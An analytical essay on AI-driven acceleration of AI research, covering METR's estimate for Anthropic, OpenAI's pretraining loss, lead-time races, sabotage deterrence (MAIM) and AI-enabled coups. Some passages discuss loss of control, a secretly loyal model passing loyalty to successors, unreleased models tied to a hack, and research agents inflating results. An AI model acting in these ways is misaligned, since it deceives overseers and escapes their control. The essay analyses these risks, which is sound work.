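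Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than it seems. Big ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this sort of work. The computer scientist John Thickstun said in an Associated Press report that attempts to have models train new AI systems had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. If Anthropic is right about how AI advances, many minor improvements might be enough.

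This argument is reasonable for choosing questions but weaker for judging results. Suppose one idea in twenty improves a model, and an agent recognises every real improvement but also mistakes one useless idea in ten for a success. Out of 100 ideas, it will report 5 real improvements and about 10 false ones. Out of 1,000, it will report 50 real ones and 95 false ones, and someone has to spend time and compute telling them apart. As experiments become cheaper to run, agents can test more ideas and will report more false improvements. The inflated write-ups in Epoch's study are therefore a more serious weakness than they might appear, even for a company that only wants incremental progress.

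Judgement could also improve the way coding did. Anthropic suggests that "research taste" may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. The next-step test gives this some support. But coding improved quickly partly because a computer can check whether code works, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research project was a good choice.

### What "leading" 26 per cent of research means

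In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development. Anthropic used "leading" to mean that Claude could complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", while people wrote the prompts and supervised the work. This differs from the ordinary meaning, in which the person leading a research project decides its direction.

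By this definition, the other 74 per cent includes work that people do with Claude. If a researcher guides Claude through debugging one step at a time, Claude hasn't led the work, even if it wrote every line. The 26 per cent is a stricter measure than the 80 per cent of merged code, so the two figures don't conflict.

OpenAI's "automated research intern", which the company says it achieved the same month, is a similar idea. It can do research tasks that people have clearly defined, under their direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

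The share of research that AI does also depends on how one counts the work. Suppose a team finishes 100 tasks and Claude leads 26 of them. If each of those 26 would take a person one hour and each of the other 74 would take four, Claude has led 26 per cent of the tasks but only 8 per cent of the work measured in hours. Hours would also be misleading if the one task that mattered that month was deciding to abandon a failing project. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share of AI-led research alongside measures of how well people oversee the company's agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor all three. Repeating the same count every few months would show whether Claude's role is growing, even if the share itself is hard to interpret.

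### Whether these figures measure progress

Neither lines of code nor the share of tasks measures research progress. *A Deafening Silence* describes a one-line correction that removed much of a model's forgetting, yet it would add far less to a count of code than a large, useless program. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

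The share of tasks is a somewhat better measure because it counts finished work, but it doesn't directly show how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no other help, the remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the gain could be larger. It could also be smaller, if the tasks Claude leads were never delaying the research or if researchers spend the time they save checking its work.

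Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work aren't a reliable alternative. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more doubtful, and argues that the figure, if true, would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. METR (2026) had reviewed a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such effects.

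A company could better measure AI's share of its research by recording every improvement used in its final training run, who or what proposed it, how much it added to the model's performance and how much compute went into finding it. If most of the gain began to come from improvements that AI proposed, AI would be doing research in the full sense, regardless of how many lines of code it wrote.

Companies have good reason to keep such a record secret, because their rivals could also learn from it what works. METR's evaluators had unusually deep access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

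## Whether the gains speed up further progress

AI can help researchers without speeding up AI progress, for instance if they spend most of their time waiting for chips. It can also speed up progress without leading to further speedups. A company that gave its engineers a better debugger might work 30 per cent faster from then on, but get no faster after that. In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement happens only when the gain produces AI that is better at research, which then speeds up progress further.

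AI almost certainly helps researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2026, METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had sped up to about twice its earlier pace, and that AI was probably the main cause. The evidence that this faster pace is accelerating progress further is much weaker.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

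The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 147 on the public index in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro about 159 in March 2026. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year and the earlier one at about 15.

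Sources differ on the comparison period. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both give it as March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, compare the pace with "a year earlier", and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares it with the previous twelve months. The longer period is stated more precisely and appears in the two most detailed summaries. The choice probably makes little difference to the estimate, because the scores of Anthropic's public models seem to have risen fairly steadily until late 2025.

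Other choices affect METR's estimate more. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

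METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that guess, if the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thought that factors other than AI probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

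Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. One reason to take the conclusion seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

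### Other explanations for the doubling

The rate of progress has doubled before without AI doing the research. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running when METR's assessment came out, points to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast at that time, when coding agents were too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

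Epoch AI found the earlier acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML, didn't show it. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task, which may be why progress on it didn't speed up. A change in training can evidently make a capability index rise twice as fast, at least for the tasks the training targets.

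However, METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning and on the compute used in each area of training, so it was well placed to notice if the company had simply caught up with OpenAI, as the late-arrival explanation holds. It still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how it ruled out the late-arrival explanation, or whether it fully did.

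The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and this seemed to match the scores quite well. The increase in model size could cause a one-time jump, while using the new models in research might explain the faster growth afterwards. If so, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's headline figure.

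### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also called an overall figure above two plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

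The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, but a company that reports only that it is below a limit doesn't tell the public how close it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

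By early November Anthropic had moved closer to that view. In its securities filing, as Cotra quotes it, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

The true figure could be above or below 2, since the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. But under Anthropic's policy, the company need only observe or expect a doubled rate of progress, and AI need only be a plausible cause of much of it. By that standard, Cotra is probably right about the speed and its cause. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, which is harder to establish.

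### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' work by much more. Cotra estimates how much in three steps.

1. **From overall progress to software.** Part of AI progress comes from training compute. If that keeps growing at its old rate, software has to speed up more than twofold to double the overall pace. The example in Anthropic's policy requires three ordinary years of software progress in one. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times the usual software pace, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
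2. **From software to labour.** Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the pace of software progress is the square root of labour times compute. With compute on its old path, labour has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the same pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the speedup needed today is 10 times.

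A tenfold speedup here is as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day, which is more useful than having ten researchers working at normal speed. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

The second step depends heavily on how well labour can replace compute. The table shows that step recalculated under other assumptions, with compute still on its old path. The last column shows what another tenfold increase in labour would achieve if software progress were already at twice its usual pace.

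| Assumption | Labour speedup if software goes 2 times as fast | Labour speedup if software goes 3 times as fast | Software pace after 10 times more labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's: equal weights, elasticity of 1 | 4 | 9 | 6.3 |
| Greenblatt's: labour 0.55, compute 0.45 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Compute has two-thirds of the weight | 8 | 27 | 4.3 |
| Equal weights, elasticity of 0.8 | 4.6 | 13.7 | 4.4 |
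| Equal weights, elasticity of 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Always below 2 |

If software progress depends strongly on compute, AI must already have sped up researchers enormously to produce the doubling, but speeding them up further would achieve less. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, researchers might already be working 27 times as fast, and a further tenfold increase in their speed would only about double the pace of software progress.

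The bottom row also shows that METR's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the most severe compute bottleneck. If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour can't quite double the pace of software progress, let alone the pace of all progress. Either labour substitutes for compute more easily than that, or something other than faster researchers caused much of the acceleration, possibly more compute for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, labour would need to speed up by only 2 to 4.5 times under Cotra's equal weights.

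### Checking the sum from the other end

The staff's figure of 12 seems to support Cotra's 10, but people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had actually made them about 20 per cent slower. Small surveys have other problems. METR reviewed Anthropic's February staff survey and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

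In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated the speedup another way, from the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with that, eight times as much code would make them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the figure falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5.

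Under Cotra's assumptions, a 2.5-fold labour speedup makes software progress about 1.6 times (√2.5) as fast. If software normally provides half of all progress, the overall pace rises to about 1.3 times the old one, at the bottom of METR's range. For late 2025, when each engineer was merging about 2.5 times as much code as before, the same method gives an overall pace of about 1.13 times the old one. AI's help with coding was therefore probably too small to explain the start of the acceleration, which is consistent with METR's view that other factors contributed.

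This check may well understate AI's contribution in the autumn of 2026, because Kwa's estimate covers the second quarter and leaves out help with reading, planning and analysing results. Even so, under Cotra's assumptions, AI could explain the whole doubling only if researchers had gone from about 2.5 times their old speed to 10 times within months. It seems more likely that AI and training improvements made by people each caused a good part of the acceleration.

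### Why a constant amount of help wears off

The third step of Cotra's argument also suggests how to tell a one-time gain from one that feeds on itself. Suppose software normally triples every year, and AI suddenly doubles the research effort. After that, the help stays at the same level while effort continues to grow at its old rate. If r is the returns to research, the pace of software progress after t years, compared with the ordinary pace, is:

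relative pace = 1 ÷ (1 − ½ × 3^(−t/r))

Progress starts at twice its normal pace. If r is 2, the pace falls to 1.4 times normal after one year and 1.2 times after two. If r is 1, it falls to 1.2 times normal after one year. The pace falls even though AI still doubles the researchers' productivity, because their faster work has used up the easier ideas and each further improvement takes more effort.

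A doubled pace that lasts several years would therefore be a sign that AI's help is still growing, provided compute and staff grow no faster than before. METR's estimate covers only about one year, and a fading boost could still look like a steady trend over that time.

The process is recursive only if Claude's contributions to the next model make that model a better researcher than it would otherwise have been. Claude's growing help with research wouldn't establish this. Anthropic keeps buying chips and hiring people, so Claude would get better at research even if it contributed nothing to its own development. Measuring recursion would require separating the effect of Claude's contributions from that of the extra chips and staff.

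### OpenAI's pretraining loss

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is lower when it gives the correct token a higher probability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's record of this measure. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted developers to use the measure for shared safety standards, and accepted that publishing the record would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

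OpenAI tested 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent, and the later model 47 per cent.

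*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the recent rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

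Such a sharp change is surprising because each further multiplication of training compute normally reduces loss by less than the one before, but the earlier rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the first stage.

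In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pre-training during those years and then fixed this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of people's ideas and then trained larger models on accumulated computing power. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough to do this.

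If gw is right, the stall and the catch-up belong to a single period. The two fitted lines give an average fall of roughly 0.05 a year over the whole record, so the recent rate is about three times the average rather than seven. A backlog of old ideas can also run out. gw's explanation seems the best at present because it fits what people at OpenAI have said and accounts for the timing. AI may still have helped by making it quicker to apply the old ideas.

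Measurement error could also explain part of the change. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the published figures may not correct for this. Pachocki's test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's suggestion, and the change in tokens came too early to explain a break in 2026.

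Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve.

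The reverse has happened at OpenAI in 2026. Its models' loss has broken from the old trend, but two indexes of their capabilities have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a capability test may let it reason over thousands. OpenAI's loss record and Anthropic's capability index don't simply confirm each other, because they measure different things at different companies.

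Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training could conceivably come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. That would be much closer to recursive self-improvement than the catch-up gw describes. He is still forecasting the avalanche, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't regard the drop in 2026 as that avalanche.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether gains can keep accelerating without more chips depends on r, the returns to research. In Eth and Davidson's simplest model, acceleration requires an r above 1. Their best guess of 1 to 4 mostly suggests acceleration, but it is very uncertain.

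The range is so wide because r depends heavily on how fast research effort grows, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose software efficiency and research compute both triple each year. With Greenblatt's weights, the extra compute multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.64, as Kwa calculates. If research labour didn't grow, r would be log 3 ÷ log 1.64, or about 2.2. If labour also doubled every year, effort would grow about 2.4-fold and r would be about 1.3. Researchers would need good records of both software progress and research effort to narrow the range.

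The same weights also raise the value of r needed for progress to speed up. With a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much labour. If the amount of experimentation stays the same, total research effort grows by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Progress then speeds up only if r is above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, which lies between the two estimates of 1.3 and 2.2. If the better software also halves the compute each experiment needs, effort doubles and the requirement drops back to 1. The number of extra experiments that better software allows on the same chips may therefore matter as much as r.

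Anthropic has some of the data needed for a better estimate, including its internal measures of algorithmic progress. METR saw those measures but couldn't publish them. Mowshowitz takes METR to have found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The public version also omits the analysis behind this conclusion, so the conclusion can't yet replace a published estimate of r.

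### What compounding or a plateau would look like

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We can't tell from the present data whether it will compound, but we might be able to tell from measurements over the next year or two.

| Measurement | If the gains compound | If they level off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI scores | They rise by well over 29 points a year, with compute growing as before | They keep rising by about 29 points a year, or slow towards 15 |
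| OpenAI's pretraining loss | It falls at the 2026 rate or faster after the backlog of ideas is used up | It flattens within a few model generations |
| Researchers' speed | Researchers get faster and software progress does too | Researchers get faster but software progress doesn't |
| Time needed for equal gains | It shrinks over several generations of models | It stays the same or grows |
| Other developers | Each one's pace keeps rising as AI does more of its research | Each one speeds up once, after adopting a new training method |

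The third row would be especially informative about compute. If researchers went from 10 to 30 times their old speed and the rate of software progress did not change, the company would be short of something other than labour, most likely chips.

Any single measurement could mislead. Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum scores on its benchmarks, so their scores could level off even as the models keep improving. A large purchase of chips could speed up growth for a year and look like compounding. Companies might also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to do in September.

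Trends also take a long time to confirm. After a year of data, METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace. If the true figure rose from 1.9 to 2.5, it would still lie inside that interval, and outsiders might not be sure of the change for many months.

A company could get an answer sooner by running the swap test on its own research. It could have last year's best model and this year's each spend a month improving the same starting model with the same chips, then compare the results on new tasks. If each generation produced a larger gain than the one before, and the resulting models were themselves better at the test, that would be direct evidence of compounding. The test would have to include expensive training runs as well as quick experiments, because a shortage of chips is one of the main things that could stop the process.

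## Whether a lead in self-improvement gives lasting power over rivals

If AI begins to accelerate its own development, one company will probably reach that point first, and that company or its government might gain power over all its rivals. Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as a position strong enough for "complete world domination". It adds that the advantage depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have enabled someone to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

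People who want the United States to stay ahead often rely on the idea that a lead in self-improvement gives lasting power over rivals. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will bring a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must keep their lead because AI could soon alter the balance of power among nations. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing combines several premises. The first is that AI could in theory give a superpower a decisive advantage, but that doesn't show that whoever automates AI research first would get one.

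Faster research gives the leader lasting power over its rivals only if the leader's AI pulls well ahead of everyone else's, the leader turns that advantage into military, cyber or economic strength, and its rivals fail to respond in time.

### How a six-month lead can grow

In a hypothetical race, two developers are six months apart. On 1 January the leader's AI takes over its research, and its pace rises tenfold. The follower reaches the same point on 1 July and speeds up just as much. By then the leader is ahead by an amount of progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. It is still only six months ahead in time, because by the next 1 January the follower will have an AI as advanced as the one the leader had on 1 July.

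As long as the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay of d months, the gap is:

gap at time t = L(t) − L(t − d)

L is the leader's total progress, measured in months at the old pace. A follower d months behind trails by the progress the leader made in the last d months, so the gap grows only while the leader is accelerating and shrinks if the leader slows down. A tenfold speedup is far above anything evaluators have measured so far. At 1.9 times the old pace, METR's figure for Anthropic, a six-month lead would equal about 11 months of progress at the old pace.

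The table shows how other events would change the example.

| What happens | Gap in old-pace progress | Gap by the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 60 months | 6 months |
| On 1 April the follower steals a model that the leader finished a month earlier | 10 months | 1 month |
| Published papers, or copying from the leader's products, let the follower speed up on 1 April | 30 months | 3 months |
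| The leader falls back to its old pace on 1 April, and the follower later does so at the same level | 33 months on 1 July, 6 months from 1 October | 6 months |
| The follower has fewer chips, and its pace rises only fivefold | 120 months after another year | 12 months and growing |

Theft is the fastest way for a rival to close the gap. A model's weights are a file, and a thief who has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Unlike stolen weapon designs, which go out of date, a stolen model that can do AI research could help the thief make the next discovery. Situational Awareness argues that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American companies greatly improve their security.

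Ideas are also harder to keep from rivals than machines are. Someone could pass on the one-line correction from *A Deafening Silence* in a short conversation. A developer can also train its own model on the answers of a rival's public model. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best models private, but it would lose the income from selling them. Rivals might still benefit from knowing that something had worked.

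Chips are much harder to copy. A follower with one-seventh of the leader's chips could run only about one-seventh as many AI researchers and experiments. It could still progress at more than one-seventh of the leader's pace, because it would be working on easier problems that the leader had already solved. But if the leader used its better AI to earn more money and buy more chips, the follower might never catch up.

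None of this requires a sudden jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a gradual takeoff could also give one project such a lead. He was answering people who thought only a single AI exploding in intelligence could do so, and he described his case as at best "just one argument among many". The formula supports the first step of his argument, since even smooth acceleration widens the gap, but it can't show whether the leader could do anything decisive with that lead.

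### Turning better AI into power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, which might require AI to locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to design a missile defence that left rivals unable to strike back.

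How quickly the leader can use its AI matters as much as how advanced the AI is. In the example, the leader has five years' worth of extra progress but only six months before the follower has the same systems. Because a hacking tool is software, it could be ready within hours. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so some offensive ability already exists before public release.

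A missile defence would take much longer. AI might design it in a week, but somebody would still have to build, test and deploy the interceptors. The defence would also have to be almost perfect. If a rival launched 300 warheads and 99 per cent were stopped, three would still get through. Detecting every submarine would probably require sensors across whole oceans. Economic strength would also grow slowly if firms and institutions take years to adopt new technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

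A six-month lead could therefore plausibly bring a serious cyber advantage, but a strategic monopoly seems unlikely in so short a time. To get one, the leader would need to hold its lead for years or make factories far faster. It could also use the first six months to stop the follower from catching up, perhaps by disabling the follower's data centres, which might turn a temporary advantage in hacking into a lasting one in AI.

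The nearest historical test is the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country to have it from July 1945 to August 1949, about 49 months, which is close to the 60 in the example. It did not come to dominate the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, and few Americans wanted another war. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but the American government didn't act on his proposal.

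They prefer to compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors, saying it would be as overwhelming as they were to the Aztecs, because superintelligence would speed up the invention of every kind of weapon, while the bomb was only one. This difference makes the nuclear precedent less reassuring. But the Spanish were also helped by thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic, so the conquest of Mexico is poor evidence that better technology is enough by itself.

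### The threat of sabotage

Rivals who expected the leader to gain a decisive advantage would probably act before it did. *Superintelligence Strategy* is mostly about what they would do.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. "Recursive AI" would carry out this process. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which amounts to the labour of a million people. An overall speedup of only tenfold, the same as in the lead-time example, would still fit a decade of AI development into a year, and it leaves plenty of room for chip shortages.

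A state might start such a recursion to get ahead, even at a high risk of losing control of it. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would accept a chance above 10 per cent of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat.

They reject three other strategies. Leaving AI developers alone would put dangerous abilities within reach of terrorists. A voluntary pause would fail because armies want the abilities meant to trigger it, and nobody could verify compliance. A single American project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, would be visible to satellites and would provoke China into attacking it or escalating in some other way.

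Their own proposal is deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under nuclear deterrence, a state that attacks can expect destruction in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spies collect information about the project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
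3. Open cyberattacks hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons hit the same targets.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this situation, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. This claim is hard to check, since successful secret sabotage would look like an ordinary technical failure. If they are right, the threat of sabotage might delay superintelligence without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthening each country's economy and armed forces.

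### Whether the threat would work

To deter recursive self-improvement, a rival has to be able to detect it. Outsiders can now learn a lot about AI hardware from satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on a site's roofs, worked out how much power the computers could use, and estimated how many chips were inside. But the same chips can serve a chatbot, train a model or run 10,000 AI researchers, and the cooling units would look much the same in each case.

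Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spies for the rest. They say an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a site's code and report only whether the site was building something destabilising, which would protect commercial secrets, though they call this speculative. Espionage may well work for now. But they also want companies to protect their models much better against theft, and the measures that keep out terrorists would probably keep out some foreign spies too. Inspections would solve this problem if the superpowers could agree on them.

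A rival also has to decide what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion as fully autonomous, unlike the AI-assisted research that companies do today, but the shift from one to the other is likely to be gradual. By Anthropic's count, Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's model research, and no obvious line separates that from 60 or 90 per cent. Waiting for 100 per cent would be risky for the rival, because a leader working at ten times the pace would make ten months of progress in each month the rival took to decide. But if the rival attacked early, it would be attacking projects that might never have become dangerous.

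*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that states should make the ladder of responses clear to one another and use the threat of sabotage to demand openness, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. This would reduce misunderstandings, but mainly about how a state would respond. The trigger for a response would remain subjective, since the paper says a project can expect sabotage if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk. Rivals would need to agree on a measurable trigger, such as a breach of a limit on how much research AI systems may do without human approval.

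The danger of escalation is the most serious objection, because the rivals have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and to put large data centres far from cities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down. But it argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

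Hendrycks and colleagues answer that projects can't easily become so resistant. Building a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. They propose that states formally agree not to try, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. This answer is good on physical defences but weaker on software. An AI that is much better at hacking may also be much better at finding and repairing flaws in its owner's systems. The leader's defences could therefore improve fastest during recursive self-improvement, when its rivals would most want to break in.

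Sabotage also delays a developer without removing its knowledge of how to build the AI. The developer can keep copies of the AI's weights in several places and start again, and it might retaliate. MAIM therefore seems more useful as a reason for superpowers to negotiate than as a stable arrangement. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, since they don't want the standoff to last for decades and hope it will push states towards verification.

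### Power inside a country

The leader in the example would also be five years ahead of its own government, courts and press. In a 2025 report for Forethought on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered how a small group might use such an advantage to seize power in its own country.

Anyone who has tried to take over a country has needed the help of soldiers, police and officials, and many coups fail because too many of these people refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would weaken this protection against coups. The Forethought report describes three ways AI could enable a takeover. A head of state might replace people with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve one person's interests. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking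 or designing weapons.

Self-improvement makes the second and third possibilities worse. A secretly loyal model that helped to build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them, and with each generation fewer people would be in a position to notice. A fast-moving company could also use extremely capable systems for months before outsiders knew they existed.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said both companies already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some want the companies to stop training new models. Others would keep the strongest models internal, though the companies could still offer outsiders products for science or business.

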